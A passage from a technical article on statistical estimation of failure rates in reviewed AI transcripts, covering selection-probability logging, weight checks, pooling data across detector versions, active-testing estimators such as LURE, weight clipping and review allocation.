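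Deduplication is easy to forget because it often happens before anyone thinks of the data as a sample. If a scheduled job produces 50 nearly identical failures, the team may keep one at random and discard the rest. If it then reviews a random half of the remaining flagged transcripts, each of the 50 had a selection probability of 1/50 × 1/2, or 1/100. A weight of 2 corrects only for the review, so it would count the 50 failures as one. They should count as 50 if the claim is about harmful outputs, but arguably as one if it is about bugs. A team that stored the size of each group of duplicates can report both numbers.

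The team can keep counts of unselected outputs even when privacy rules require it to delete the transcripts. A table of counts by day, task type, flag and detector version is usually enough.

### Errors in the log

Agarwal, Bird and colleagues also measured how much damage bad records do. They trained a policy on 80% of one day's MSN data and compared its estimated performance on those data with its performance on the other 20%. With correct records, the two estimates always agreed to within 5%. They then introduced kinds of errors they had seen in practice. The last column gives a similar mistake in a review system.

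| What they changed in the training data | Factor by which the estimates differed | Similar mistake in review |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced 10% of the chosen articles but kept the original probabilities | 3.0 | Someone adds transcripts to the queue by hand, and the log shows the normal audit rate |
| Added a feature marking which article the system had chosen | 8.7 | A new monitor trains on a queue name that will not exist when it runs |
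| Reset the browsing history in 20% of records | 1.2 | A new detector version overwrites stored scores |
| Removed user demographics | 2.4 | A retention rule deletes part of the detector's input |
| Let clicks on two popular articles arrive early | 1.3 | Obvious failures get labels days before subtle ones |

The sizes come from one day on one site and would differ elsewhere. The replaced-choice error arose at MSN because editors sometimes locked an article in place, for instance for breaking news. Typical systems then record the editors' article with the probability of a different article.

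Recording the wrong selection probability for even a few transcripts could ruin an estimate. Suppose an engineer searches the month's unflagged transcripts for suspicious ones and adds 50 to the review queue, 20 of which turn out to be failures. If the log records the audit's selection probability of 1% for them, those 20 add 2,000 failures to an estimate that should total 2,000. It is safest to leave the engineer's picks out of the weighted estimate, except for any that the random audit also drew.

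To know which ones those are, the team must be able to repeat its draw. The Decision Service can repeat its draws because it seeds its random number generator with identifiers for the event and the application, and stores which version of the policy made each decision. Agarwal, Bird and colleagues say that this ability helped them diagnose many faults. They found some by locating the point where the repeated run diverged from the original, which revealed, for example, missing data.

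The other main protection is to record the context, the action and the probability at the time of the decision, and to attach the reward later using the event's identifier. If the log only points to a database entry, anyone who trains on it later will use the entry's current contents, which may have changed since the decision.

To deal with uneven delays, the Decision Service waits the same length of time for every reward, ten minutes in MSN's case, and records a default such as zero if none has arrived. A review team can copy the fixed wait but not the default, because an unfinished review doesn't show that a transcript is harmless. The team should count that transcript as not reviewed and account for this in the selection probabilities of the others.

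### Checking that the weights add up

Comparing the sum of the weights with the size of the target population catches several of these errors. A transcript enters the dataset with probability π and, if selected, has a weight of 1/π, so on average it contributes π × 1/π = 1 to the sum. The weights should therefore add up to about the size of the target population.

In the sample selected by flag, the 5,490 flagged transcripts each have a weight of 2 and the 9,890 unflagged ones each have a weight of 100. The weights sum to 999,980, which matches the total of 1,000,000 transcripts except for a difference of 20 due to rounding.

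Now suppose the review queue fills up and silently drops half of the audit sample, so reviewers read 4,945 unflagged transcripts and find five failures.

| | As planned | Half the audit dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the weights | 999,980 | 505,480 |
| Estimated failures | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Estimated recall | 50% | 67% |
| Failure rate, Horvitz–Thompson | 0.20% | 0.15% |
| Failure rate, Hájek | 0.20% | 0.30% |

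The 1,500 failures and the recall of 67% look plausible, but the weights sum to about 505,000 in a population of a million, which is obviously wrong. The problem isn't visible in the Hájek estimate because it divides by this sum, so a team that uses it should still check the sum.

How close should the sum be? If the team drew a fixed number from each group, it should match exactly, apart from rounding. If it drew each transcript independently, the sum varies with a standard deviation of

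√( Σ (1 − π) / π ),

taken over the whole population, which is about 9,900 here. Anything between 980,000 and 1,020,000 is then unremarkable.

The team's response to a shortfall depends on how the transcripts went missing. If the queue dropped them regardless of content, the real selection probability of an unflagged transcript was 0.5%, and a weight of 200 restores both the sum and the 2,000 failures. But if the queue filled up every afternoon, evening transcripts had no chance of review. By doubling the other weights, the team would be assuming that evening transcripts are like morning ones. The team could tell the two cases apart from an hourly record of reviewer capacity.

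The check catches more errors if the team repeats it for every group whose size it knows. Suppose reviewers send back all the very long transcripts and draw shorter unflagged ones in their place. The weights still add up to a million overall, but the weights of the long transcripts add up to zero. Even the group sums won't show that a reviewer skipped transcripts because they looked like failures and would take an hour to label, if the replacements came from the same groups.

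### Sampling by risk score at Pinterest

The Pinterest system that Dobi and colleagues describe does all this every day at scale. The general form of its sampling weight is

w = C^ν · (s^γ + ε),

where C is again the item's number of views, s its risk score and ε a small constant. (This w controls the sampling and is not the selection weight.)

The exponents ν and γ set how strongly views and risk score affect the draw. With ν = 1 and γ = 0, the system samples by views alone. Pinterest uses 1 for both, so an item that scores 0.9 is about nine times as likely to enter the sample as one that scores 0.1 with the same number of views. With γ = 4, it would be more than 6,000 times as likely.

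Dobi and colleagues compared a year of daily runs using the score with sampling by views alone, for the same number of labels. In three policy areas, the score raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4. These figures come from production, but they are only relative because Pinterest keeps the underlying rates confidential.

A simulation in the same paper shows that more violations do not bring an equal gain in precision. It used 300,000 artificial items, about 0.5% of them violations, and drew 500 samples of 10,000 items for each value of γ. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted examples that would give about the same precision.

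| γ | Violations in the sample | Width of the 95% interval (γ = 1 is 1.00) | Effective sample size, as a share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 1.85 | 100% |
| 1 | 1.9% | 1.00 | 43% |
| 2 | About 5% | 0.85 | 8% |
| 4 | 20% | 2.9 | About 1% |

The 5% and the 100% follow from the simulation's settings. Going from γ = 0 to γ = 1 nearly quadrupled the violations and narrowed the interval by 46%, which would take about 3.4 times as many labels at γ = 0. At γ = 4, violations made up a fifth of the sample, but the interval was nearly three times as wide as at γ = 1 because a few low-scoring items with very large weights dominated every estimate. The average estimate was also off by 7.5%. Dobi and colleagues recommend the smallest γ that yields enough violations.

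In another simulation, they made the score worse at separating violations from acceptable content, as happens when a safety model goes out of date.

| Quality of the score | Violations in the sample | Width of the interval | Bias, relative to the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.9% | 1.00 | −0.2% |
| Moderate drift | 1.2% | 1.27 | 0.0% |
| Severe drift | 0.8% | 1.63 | +0.2% |

A worse score wasted labels and widened the intervals by 27% and 63%, but the estimates stayed almost unbiased because they divide by the probability that the system actually used. The effective sample size hardly changed even though precision fell, so Pinterest's dashboards also track the number of violations found.

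The simulations do not prove that the real system is unbiased, so Pinterest also checks for bias whenever it replaces the model that produces the scores. It samples with both the old and the new scores, and sometimes also without scores, and confirms that the estimates agree within their statistical error. So far, the widths of the intervals have changed modestly, but the estimates have not shifted.

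Each run saves the sampling key that determines the selection probabilities, the sampled items with their weights, and the labels with the versions of the prompt, policy and model used to produce them. It also saves each item's views broken down by country, part of the site and age of the content. With these records, analysts can use one daily sample to answer questions that nobody had asked when the system drew it, such as whether violations rose in one country. A team that reviews transcripts could do the same by storing each transcript's product, task type and language.

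The smallest change the system can detect depends on the number of labels. At typical settings of 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day for each policy area, comparing weekly averages reveals relative changes as small as 5% to 6.5%. Few teams could pay people to read that much, but Pinterest can afford it because a language model does the labelling.

### Reconstructing probabilities that nobody logged

Many teams will discover that they need selection probabilities only after they have selected their data. Strehl, Langford and Kakade (2010), in *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data*, worked out what can be done with a log that lacks them. *Beyond IPS* (2026) deals with the same problem in multi-stage ad systems that did not log their probabilities.

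Their log came from an online advertising company whose system may have chosen ads by fixed rules, without randomness. They noticed that a fixed rule that changes over time can be treated as a random one. If a site shows ad A on a certain page all of Monday and ad B all of Tuesday, and the two days' visitors are alike, the result is the same as if the site had tossed a coin for each visitor. They therefore estimated the probability of showing an ad on a page as the fraction of that page's views that included the ad.

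Selection probabilities estimated from several days of data are reliable only if the days are alike. Strehl and colleagues give an example in which ad A runs out of budget after the first day, and only ad B appears on the second. Over both days, each ad has an estimated probability of 1/2. But B's actual probability on the second day was 1, so an evaluation on that day's data counts each click twice and overestimates the system's performance by a factor of two. On the same data, a policy that always shows A scores zero, even if A is the better ad.

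A team that lowered its detector's threshold halfway through a month could make the same mistake. A transcript that scored between the old and new thresholds seems to have had a 50% chance of review. But if the failures in that range all came from a product launched in the second half of the month, the team read every one, and a weight of 2 would count each one twice.

Errors in estimated probabilities distort the weights most when the probabilities are small. If the true probability is 1.5% and the estimate is 1%, the weight is 50% too large, while the same half-point error at a probability of 50% changes the weight by about 1%. Strehl and colleagues limit this distortion by raising every estimated probability below a chosen floor to that floor, a form of clipping. Their results depended heavily on the floor. For a policy that picked at random among the ads seen on a page, the estimated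 click rate was 1.11% with a floor of 5% and 1.54% with a floor of 1%.

Reconstructed weights are hard to evaluate because the missing outcomes are usually unavailable for comparison. Pan and Pan (2026) could make this comparison in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, which studies tests of whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answer. In their test, a model attempts an arithmetic problem, then gets the same problem with one intermediate value changed, and passes if it gives the correct new answer. Some researchers run such analyses only on problems that the model originally solved, which is a form of selection.

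The model GLM-5.3 solved 515 of 1,000 problems. Its pass rate was 58.1% on those and 50.7% on all 1,000, a gap of 7.4 percentage points. Pan and Pan tried to recover the 50.7% from the 515 solved problems. They estimated each problem's chance of being among the 515 from its number of editable steps, and weighted each solved problem by the inverse of that chance.

| Method | Estimated pass rate | Share of the gap removed |
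|---|---|---|
| No weights | 58.1% | – |
| Weights from a logistic model | 56.4% | 23% |
| Weights from a separate rate for each number of steps | 55.5% | 34% |
| All 1,000 problems | 50.7% | 100% |

The more flexible model helped a little, but at least two-thirds of the gap remained with either model. Solved problems were still more likely to be selected than unsolved ones with the same number of steps, so selection depended on something the weights left out. A richer set of features might have removed more of the gap. The study also doesn't compare reconstructed probabilities with logged ones directly, because the problems weren't selected at random and so had no true probabilities to log. It does show how much bias can remain after a correction that looks reasonable. A team whose reviewers picked whatever drew their attention is in a similar position.

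There is a well-known result that seems to point the other way. In 2003, the econometricians Hirano, Imbens and Ridder proved that weighting by estimated probabilities can be more precise than weighting by the true ones, if the model for the probabilities is right. The reason is that estimated probabilities adjust for the luck of the draw. In the earlier example with 20 agentic transcripts and 80 chats, the planned probabilities gave an impossible Horvitz–Thompson estimate of 165% for the harmless share. The shares actually reviewed were 3/20 and 2/80, and weights based on those give 87%, close to the true 92%. (The estimated failure rate moves from 10% to 13%, slightly further from the true 8%, so a single draw can still get worse.)

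This advantage is tiny for rare failures. Suppose each unflagged transcript has an independent chance π of being reviewed, and that D of the unflagged transcripts, a fraction q, are failures. The estimated number of failures has variance D · (1 − π) / π if the team uses the planned probability, and about (1 − q) times that if it uses the share actually reviewed. Since q is 0.1%, using the actual share would reduce the variance by about 0.1%.

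Logging the selection probabilities is still worthwhile, because the result requires that selection depended only on variables the team recorded, and logging is how a team makes sure of that. A team that has both the probabilities and the group counts can start from the planned weights and rescale them within each group to match the known totals. Without these records, a team has to assume that its model includes whatever influenced the reviewers' choices.

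## Pooling data from successive detectors and thresholds

Over a year, a team may retrain its detector several times and move the threshold in between, so its reviewed transcripts come from several selection rules. Because failures are scarce, the team will want to pool the transcripts, but the correct weight for each one depends on the claim the team wants to make.

### Weights from the wrong month

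Suppose the detector had a strict threshold in January and flagged only the 1,000 highest-scoring transcripts, including 400 failures. In February the team lowered the threshold to the usual one, which flagged 10,980 transcripts, including 1,000 failures. Each month had a million transcripts, including 2,000 failures, and the team reviewed half of the flagged transcripts and 1% of the rest. An analyst later weights the January data by the flag each transcript would have received under the February threshold.

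| January failures by score | In the month | Chance of review | Found | Weighted by January's rule | Weighted by February's flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above both thresholds | 400 | 1/2 | 200 | 400 | 400 |
| Between the thresholds | 600 | 1/100 | 6 | 600 | 12 |
| Below both thresholds | 1,000 | 1/100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | | 216 | 2,000 | 1,412 |

The six failures between the thresholds came from January's audit sample, so each represents 100 failures, but the analyst counts each as two. The February threshold then appears to have a recall of 29% (412 of 1,412), but its true recall is 50%. Changing the detector can cause an error in the other direction, as in the earlier example where the estimate rose to almost 29,000.

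Calculating new weights from the pooled counts doesn't fix this. Over the two months, 21,960 transcripts score above the February threshold and the team reviewed about 6,090 of them, which gives a weight of 3.6. The 706 failures among the reviewed transcripts would then represent about 2,550, although there were 2,000. In January the team reviewed half of the riskiest transcripts but only 1% of the others above the February threshold, so no single weight is right for both groups. Each transcript's weight has to come from the rule the team was using when it selected that transcript.

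### Adding up the months

If the claim is about what actually happened in each period, every transcript keeps its own period's probability, and the team adds the monthly estimates. Suppose March has 1.5 million transcripts and 4,500 failures. January and March together then have 6,500 failures in 2.5 million transcripts, a rate of 0.26%. (Averaging the monthly rates of 0.2% and 0.3% would give 0.25%, because it ignores the difference in traffic.)

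This method does not assume that the months are alike. But a failure that January's detector missed keeps its weight of 100 even if a later detector would flag it easily. The team can do better if both detectors scanned the same transcripts, or if it is willing to assume that the two months' traffic came from one distribution.

### Combining two chances of selection

For example, two independent reviews could each have drawn a failure that the old detector missed and the new one caught, with probability 0.01 under the old rule and 0.5 under the new one. This failure should add 1 to the total, and each review by itself gives an unbiased estimate of that contribution. The old review's estimate is 100 if it drew the failure and 0 if it didn't, while the new review's estimate is 2 or 0.

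The team can average the two estimates, or divide the number of times the reviews drew the failure by the expected number of draws, 0.01 + 0.5 = 0.51.

| Which review drew the failure | Probability | Average of the two estimates | Combined denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |
| New only | 0.495 | 1 | 1.96 |
| Old only | 0.005 | 50 | 1.96 |
| Both | 0.005 | 51 | 3.92 |

Both methods give 1 on average, but the first has a variance of (99 + 1) / 4 = 25 and the second a variance of about 1. The first is unstable because it occasionally counts one failure as 50.

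The combined denominator comes from computer graphics. A renderer estimates how bright a surface looks by following randomly chosen paths of light, and different ways of choosing the paths suit different parts of a scene. Veach and Guibas (1995), in *Optimally Combining Sampling Techniques for Monte Carlo Rendering*, showed how to combine samples from several such techniques without bias. The general method is called multiple importance sampling, and its best-known version is the balance heuristic. In the two-technique form that Hanrahan (2002) gives in *Multiple Importance Sampling*, a sample from technique i has its usual value f / pᵢ multiplied by pᵢ / (p₁ + p₂). The probability pᵢ cancels:

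[pᵢ / (p₁ + p₂)] · (f / pᵢ) = f / (p₁ + p₂).

It therefore makes no difference which technique produced the sample.

Agarwal, Basu and colleagues (2017), in *Effective Evaluation Using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers*, proved that for logs from several policies this estimator never has a higher variance than the plain average. Their argument also works for review data. If m independent reviews could have drawn a failure with probabilities πₖ, the variances are

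average: (1/m²) · Σ 1/πₖ − 1/m

combined denominator: 1 / Σ πₖ − Σ πₖ² / (Σ πₖ)².

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the first term is never larger for the combined denominator, and the amount subtracted is never smaller.

To see how much this can matter over a whole month, suppose both detectors scan the example month and the team carries out two independent reviews, one for each detector. Each review covers half the transcripts its detector flagged and 1% of the rest. The new detector again catches 40% of overt failures and 80% of subtle ones. Of the 2,000 failures, both detectors flag 440, exactly one flags 1,320, and neither flags 240.

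| Method | Standard error of the estimated 2,000 failures |
|---|---|
| Old review only | 316 |
| New review only | 284 |
| Average of the two estimates | 212 |
| Combined denominator | 116 |

Averaging would take more than three times as much reviewing to match the precision of the combined denominator. Nearly all of the gain comes from the 1,320 failures that only one detector flagged. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 240 that neither flagged, which have a combined probability of only 0.02.

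If the two draws are independent, the team can instead count each reviewed transcript once and divide by its chance of entering at least one review. For the single failure, that chance is 1 − 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505, and the variance is slightly lower, at 0.98. But dividing by the sum of the probabilities gives an unbiased estimate even if the draws are not independent.

### Assuming that two months are alike

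Two months of different transcripts can also share a denominator if their traffic comes from the same distribution. With N₁ transcripts in the first month and N₂ in the second, the estimated failure rate is

Σ y / (N₁π₁ + N₂π₂),

where the sum covers the reviewed transcripts from both months, and π₁ and π₂ are the probabilities that each transcript would have had under the two rules.

This formula can use data from a month in which the team had no audit because, as Agarwal, Basu and colleagues point out, only the combination of selection rules has to cover every kind of transcript. Suppose reviewers read half of the flagged transcripts in both January and February, but audited 1% of the unflagged ones only in February. Averaging the two months' separate estimates gives 1,500 failures a month, because January's estimate misses all 1,000 unflagged failures. The combined denominator gives the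 correct 2,000, because every kind of transcript had some chance of selection in February.

But the result holds only if the months are alike. Suppose a product launches in February and has 1,000 failures that month. Each has a 50% chance of review under the February rule and would have had a 1% chance under the January rule. Reviewers find 500 of them. February's own weights give the correct total of 1,000, while the combined denominator gives 500 / 0.51, or about 980 for each month and 1,960 for both. If the product had existed only in January, with the same 1,000 failures, reviewers would have found ten, and the combined estimate for both months would be about 39.

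The data test the assumption only weakly. With standard errors of about 300 on each month's estimate, the team could easily miss a rise from 2,000 failures to 2,400. It needs other reasons to believe that the months are alike, such as an unchanged model and a stable mix of products.

### Can discarding old data help?

The combined denominator is not always best. Agarwal, Basu and colleagues give an example with two possible inputs and two possible outputs, where the right output earns 10 and the wrong one earns 1. They want to evaluate a policy that is right 80% of the time, using one record from a policy right 20% of the time and one from a policy right 90% of the time.

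| Estimate | Variance |
|---|---|
| Average, each record with its own probability | 64.27 |
| Combined denominator | 12.43 |
| Second policy's record only | 4.27 |
| Average weighted by each policy's precision | 4.19 |

Here, including the first policy's record makes the estimate worse unless the record gets a very small weight, about 2% in the last row. In experiments on three classification datasets, precision weighting did better when the old policies differed greatly, and the combined denominator did better when they were similar.

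The two detectors in the running example also differ greatly, but precision weighting gives a standard error of 211, hardly better than the plain average's. Each detector is good at finding a different kind of failure, so no single weight for a whole review suits both kinds. Precision weights also have to be estimated, and a review whose audit happened to find no failures would look very precise and get a large weight just when its estimate was too low.

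Kallus, Saito and Uehara (2020), in *Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Logging Policies*, found an estimator that does at least as well as both methods in large samples. It adds predictions to the combined denominator, in the same way as the doubly robust estimator described earlier. For two reviews of the same transcripts, each transcript would contribute

ρ + [(s₁ + s₂) / (π₁ + π₂)] · (y − ρ),

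where ρ is its predicted chance of failure, and s₁ and s₂ are 1 if the corresponding review drew it and 0 otherwise. Kallus and colleagues also proved that knowing which policy produced a record cannot reduce the minimum variance any further.

Their result requires accurate predictions, which are hardest to get for the failures that matter most here. If the model gives a missed failure a 0.1% chance of being a failure, then y − ρ is 0.999, and the prediction removes almost none of the variance.

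### Keeping old detectors

To compute the combined denominator, the team needs each reviewed transcript's selection probability under every rule, including rules that never applied to it. It therefore has to run the old detector on February's reviewed transcripts and the new one on January's. It can skip the unreviewed transcripts, so it scores about 15,000 a month instead of a million.

Agarwal, Basu and colleagues call this "a very mild assumption", because developers control their old policies and can store the code. It is less mild for AI monitoring, because a detector may rely on another company's model that is no longer available, or on account data that the team has since deleted. Even with the old score, the team needs its records of the old selection rule to work out the probability.

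The safest time to collect the scores is at the changeover, while both detectors still work. A team can run both on the transcripts it reviews and store the two scores. (Pinterest's practice of sampling with old and new scores, described earlier, is a check for bias at the same point.) If an old score is missing and can't be reproduced, the team should use each period's own probabilities, which give a noisier but still unbiased estimate.

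### When earlier labels influence later selection

What reviewers find often becomes training data for the next detector, so one month's labels affect which transcripts the team selects the next month. This does no harm if the team applies the new detector only to new traffic and records the selection probabilities. Van Tulder and Loog (2022), in *On the reusability of samples in active learning*, describe one such method, by Beygelzimer and colleagues, which considers each example once and selects it with a probability p that can depend on all earlier labels. The weight 1/p is still correct because p is fixed before anyone sees that example's label.

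Rescoring old transcripts with the retrained detector is riskier. Suppose each month has 1,000 failures of a kind that both detectors miss. January's audit finds ten, and the team trains the new detector on them, but it learns to recognise only those ten transcripts and not others of the kind. When the team rescores the ten, their combined probability is 0.51 instead of 0.02, so they add only 20 failures to the monthly estimate instead of 500. The ten found in February still add 500, so the total is 520 instead of 1,000. Using each month's own probabilities avoids this error.

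The team needs a different correction if it keeps drawing from the same fixed set of transcripts and updates its detector between draws. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) studies this problem in active learning, where a model chooses the examples that people label next. These examples tend to be difficult, so their plain average overstates the error rate. Weighting each example by 1 / (Nq), where N is the size of the set and q is the chance of choosing that example on that draw, is also wrong. Every draw after the first covers only the remaining examples, and this weight leaves out those already labelled.

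Their first correction treats the two parts separately. At each draw, it adds up the known losses of the examples already labelled, estimates the total loss of the rest from the new example, and divides by N. (The loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise if the goal is a failure rate.) This gives an unbiased estimate at every draw, but a simple average of the estimates gives too much weight to examples drawn early. The improved version, called the levelled unbiased risk estimator or LURE, removes that imbalance. For M labelled examples with losses Lₘ, it is

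LURE = (1/M) · Σ vₘ · Lₘ

vₘ = 1 + [(N − M) / (N − m)] · [1 / ((N − m + 1) · qₘ) − 1],

where qₘ is the chance of picking the m-th example from the N − m + 1 that remained. If every remaining example had the same chance, the last bracket is zero and the weight is 1. The weights are also all 1 if the team labels the whole set.

In an example small enough to check by hand, one of four transcripts is a failure, and the team reads two. On the first draw, the failure has a 40% chance of being picked, and each harmless transcript has a 20% chance. If the first transcript is harmless, the team updates its detector, and the failure's chance of being picked second rises to 2/3.

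| When the team reads the failure | Probability | Plain average | Simple weights 1 / (Nq) | LURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 50% | 31.25% | 37.5% |
| Second | 0.4 | 50% | 18.75% | 25% |
| Never | 0.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Expected estimate | | 40% | 20% | 25% |

Only LURE gives the true rate of 25% on average. It requires every remaining transcript to have some chance of selection at each draw. Otherwise, the estimate is too low by the total loss of the ignored transcripts divided by N.

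In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) used LURE to estimate language models' losses on text classification tasks. On four datasets, with up to 400 labels, LURE's error was typically 32% lower than that of random sampling. They set up the model that guided the selection once, using a small random set of labelled examples, and never updated it, so a team can benefit from this kind of sampling without retraining between draws.

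Their method did poorly on one dataset because of wrong labels. Of the 45 examples with the highest losses, 75% were mislabelled. These labels probably did so much harm because a strong model scores such examples as easy and rarely selects them, so each one selected gets a large weight, as a wrong label in an audit sample does.

LURE also assumes that the model under evaluation did not learn from the labelled examples, so a team can't use it to evaluate a retrained detector on the finds it was trained on. When Farquhar and colleagues applied the correction during training, it improved linear regression but made neural networks slightly worse in most of their tests. The networks overfitted, which makes the measured loss too low. Choosing difficult examples makes it too high, so the two errors partly cancelled until the correction removed the second.

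Even correct weights cannot supply examples that an old detector rarely selected. Van Tulder and Loog built a dataset in which a linear classifier ignored two small clusters that a more flexible classifier could have learned. When they used the linear classifier to select the training data, the flexible one did worse than with a random sample of the same size, despite the correct weights. Results on real datasets were mixed, and dropping the weights sometimes helped.

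### Has the traffic changed or the detector?

Suppose that after a retraining, the number of failures among flagged transcripts rises from 1,000 to 1,200 a month. At least three explanations fit.

| Explanation | Failures in the month | Flagged failures | Unflagged failures | Expected finds in a 1% audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The new detector's recall is 60% | 2,000 | 1,200 | 800 | 8 |
| Recall is still 50%, but all failures rose by a fifth | 2,400 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 12 |
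| The detector is no better, but subtle failures tripled | 4,000 | 1,200 | 2,800 | 28 |

We can't distinguish these cases from the flagged transcripts alone, however we weight them. Running the old detector on the new traffic helps only partly. If it still catches 1,000 failures, the new detector has probably improved. But if it also catches 1,200, the total could be 2,400, or it could be 4,000 if the additional failures are subtle, because the old detector catches only a tenth of those.

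A large enough audit provides the missing information. Twenty-eight finds would stand out clearly from the usual 10, but one month's audit is too small to distinguish 8 from 12. Over five months the expected totals would be 40 and 60, which is just about enough to tell the two apart.

The audit must start before the detector changes. If it starts with the new detector, the team can estimate the current number of failures but has no earlier estimate to compare it with. The reviewers also need to apply the same standard throughout, since a stricter definition of failure would look like a change in the traffic. The team can check this by mixing some old audit transcripts into the current queue and seeing whether reviewers give them the same labels as before.

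## Large weights, effective sample size and clipping

In the sample selected by flag, the 500 flagged failures each have a weight of 2 and the ten from the audit each have a weight of 100, so each group represents 1,000 of the month's 2,000 failures. These weights are correct, and the estimate is right on average. But the audit could easily have turned up seven or 13 failures instead of ten, and the estimated total would then have been 1,700 or 2,300.

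### Effective sample size

The survey statistician Leslie Kish proposed a simple measure of the precision that unequal weights cost:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

Kish's formula comes from the variance of a weighted average. If the examples vary independently with variance σ², and the weights w are unrelated to the values, that variance is σ² · Σw² / (Σw)². An ordinary average of n examples has variance σ² / n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the formula.

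For the 510 failures it gives

2,000² / (500 · 2² + 10 · 100²) = 4,000,000 / 102,000 ≈ 39.

An estimate of recall, or of the share of failures that are subtle, therefore has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. With 510 equally weighted failures, it would be 2.2 points. A random sample of 15,380 transcripts, which takes the same amount of reading, would contain about 31 failures. The enrichment has therefore helped the team very little with questions about failures in general. The standard error of the estimated failure count is about 316, compared with 358 for the random sample.

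The effective sample size depends on which examples go into the formula. The 500 flagged failures all have the same weight, so their effective sample size is 500 for questions about flagged failures. For all 15,380 transcripts together, it is about 10,100, or 66% of the number of labels. Reporting only this high figure would hide the problem, because it pools the ten failures that have a weight of 100 with thousands of harmless transcripts that have the same weight.

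The effective sample size of 10,100 is also misleading because it implies a standard error of about 444 for the failure count, which is larger than random sampling would give. The true standard error is 316. Kish's formula assumes that weights and values are unrelated, but here failures mostly have small weights. The formula serves as a quick warning sign, but the team should calculate the standard error directly from the sampling design.

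### Clipping

Statisticians often cap large weights, a practice called clipping or truncation. With a cap of 20, the 500 flagged failures still count as 1,000, but the ten from the audit count as only 200. Dividing the total of 1,200 by the population of a million transcripts gives a failure rate of 0.12%, when the true rate is 0.2%. Dividing it by the sum of the clipped weights, 208,780, gives 0.57%. The second estimate is too high because clipping removes most of the weight of the harmless transcripts, nearly all of which are unflagged, but less than half of the weight of the failures.

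When the team divides by the population size, clipping reduces the standard error of the failure count from 316 to about 70 but makes the estimate 800 too low on average. The best cap for this sample, about 91, reduces the root mean squared error only from 316 to 302, and to find it the team would have to know how many failures it had missed.

When weights are more extreme, clipping can reduce the error more but still leave the estimate hardly better than having no audit. Suppose the team had audited only one unflagged transcript in 10,000, or about 99 in all. Most such audits find no failures, and each failure found counts as 10,000, so the typical error is about 3,160. Capping the weights at 1,000 reduces this to about 950, but ignoring the unflagged transcripts altogether would give an error of about 1,000.

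Gentler adjustments come from work on training, where some bias can be worth accepting for stability. Kimura and Hino describe two. One raises each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1, so that λ = 0.5 takes square roots. The other uses *relative weights*,

P(x) / [(1 − λ) · P(x | s = 1) + λ · P(x)],

which can never exceed 1/λ. Applied to the flag instead of x, and dividing by the sum of the weights each time, they give these estimates:

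| Weights | Weight of an unflagged transcript, relative to a flagged one | Failure rate | Recall | Effective number of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 0.20% | 50% | 39 |
| Relative, λ = 0.5 | 20 | 0.34% | 71% | 107 |
| Clipped at 20 | 10 | 0.57% | 83% | 240 |
| Square roots | 7 | 0.76% | 88% | 326 |
| None | 1 | 3.3% | 98% | 510 |

Heavier clipping raises the effective number of failures but makes the estimates worse. A large effective sample size after clipping is therefore evidence only that the estimate is stable, not that it is accurate.

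### Pareto smoothing and control variates

Pareto smoothing is another way to limit the largest weights, and it usually causes less bias than a flat cap. It fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard curve for heavy tails, to the largest weights and replaces each one with the value the curve predicts for its rank. The fit also gives k, a measure of how heavy the tail is. The usual advice is to distrust the weighted estimate if k exceeds about 0.7.

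The method suits weights that vary continuously, such as those from sampling by a detector's score. It does nothing for the sample selected by flag, because the 9,890 largest weights are all exactly 100, which leaves no tail to smooth. The team would also get no warning from the value of k.

Control variates leave the weights alone and use cheap predictions to reduce the variance. Suppose an inexpensive model reads all 989,020 unflagged transcripts. Write g = 1 if it marks a transcript as a failure and 0 otherwise, and G for the number that it marks. The estimated number of unflagged failures is then

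Σ w · (y − λg) + λG,

where the sum covers the audit sample and λ is a constant that the team chooses. On average, the weighted sum subtracts λG and the last term adds it back. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any fixed λ, however poor the model. With λ = 1 this is the doubly robust estimator described earlier, with yes-or-no predictions.

Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, apply the same correction to LURE, the estimator for sampling without replacement. The best λ multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the original estimate and the correction, but a poor λ can increase the variance. They suggest λ = 1 for a strong model and expect it to help if ρ is above 1/2. They suggest λ = 1/2 as a safer choice, which should help if ρ is above 1/4.

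Suppose the cheap model detects 600 of the 1,000 unflagged failures and wrongly marks 988 (0.1%) of the harmless transcripts as failures. The correlation is then about 0.48.

| λ | Standard error of the estimated 2,000 failures |
|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 316 |
| 0.38 (the best value) | 278 |
| 0.5 | 283 |
| 1 | 372 |

Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes the full correction harmful, because false alarms outnumber the failures that the model recognises. Estimating λ from the same labels introduces a bias that disappears as the number of labels grows. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues tested their method on tables of numerical data and on image classification, where they report smaller errors than existing methods, but they did not test it on rare failures.

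### Allocating the reviews

It is better to avoid very large weights when drawing the sample. If group h has N_h transcripts, the team reads n_h of them, and σ_h is the standard deviation of the label within the group, the estimated number of failures has a variance of roughly

Σ N_h² · σ_h² / n_h.

For a fixed total amount of reading, the variance is smallest when n_h is proportional to N_h · σ_h, a rule called Neyman allocation. For a rare failure with rate p, σ is close to √p, so the best sampling rate rises only with the square root of the failure rate. Flagged transcripts fail about 90 times as often as unflagged ones, so the team should have sampled them about nine times as heavily, but it sampled them 50 times as heavily.

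With 15,380 reviews, that means reading about 1,400 flagged transcripts and 13,980 unflagged ones.

| Sampling rate, flagged to unflagged | Failures found | Approximate standard error of the count | Effective number of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 31 | 358 | 31 |
| 5 to 1 | 88 | 282 | 49 |
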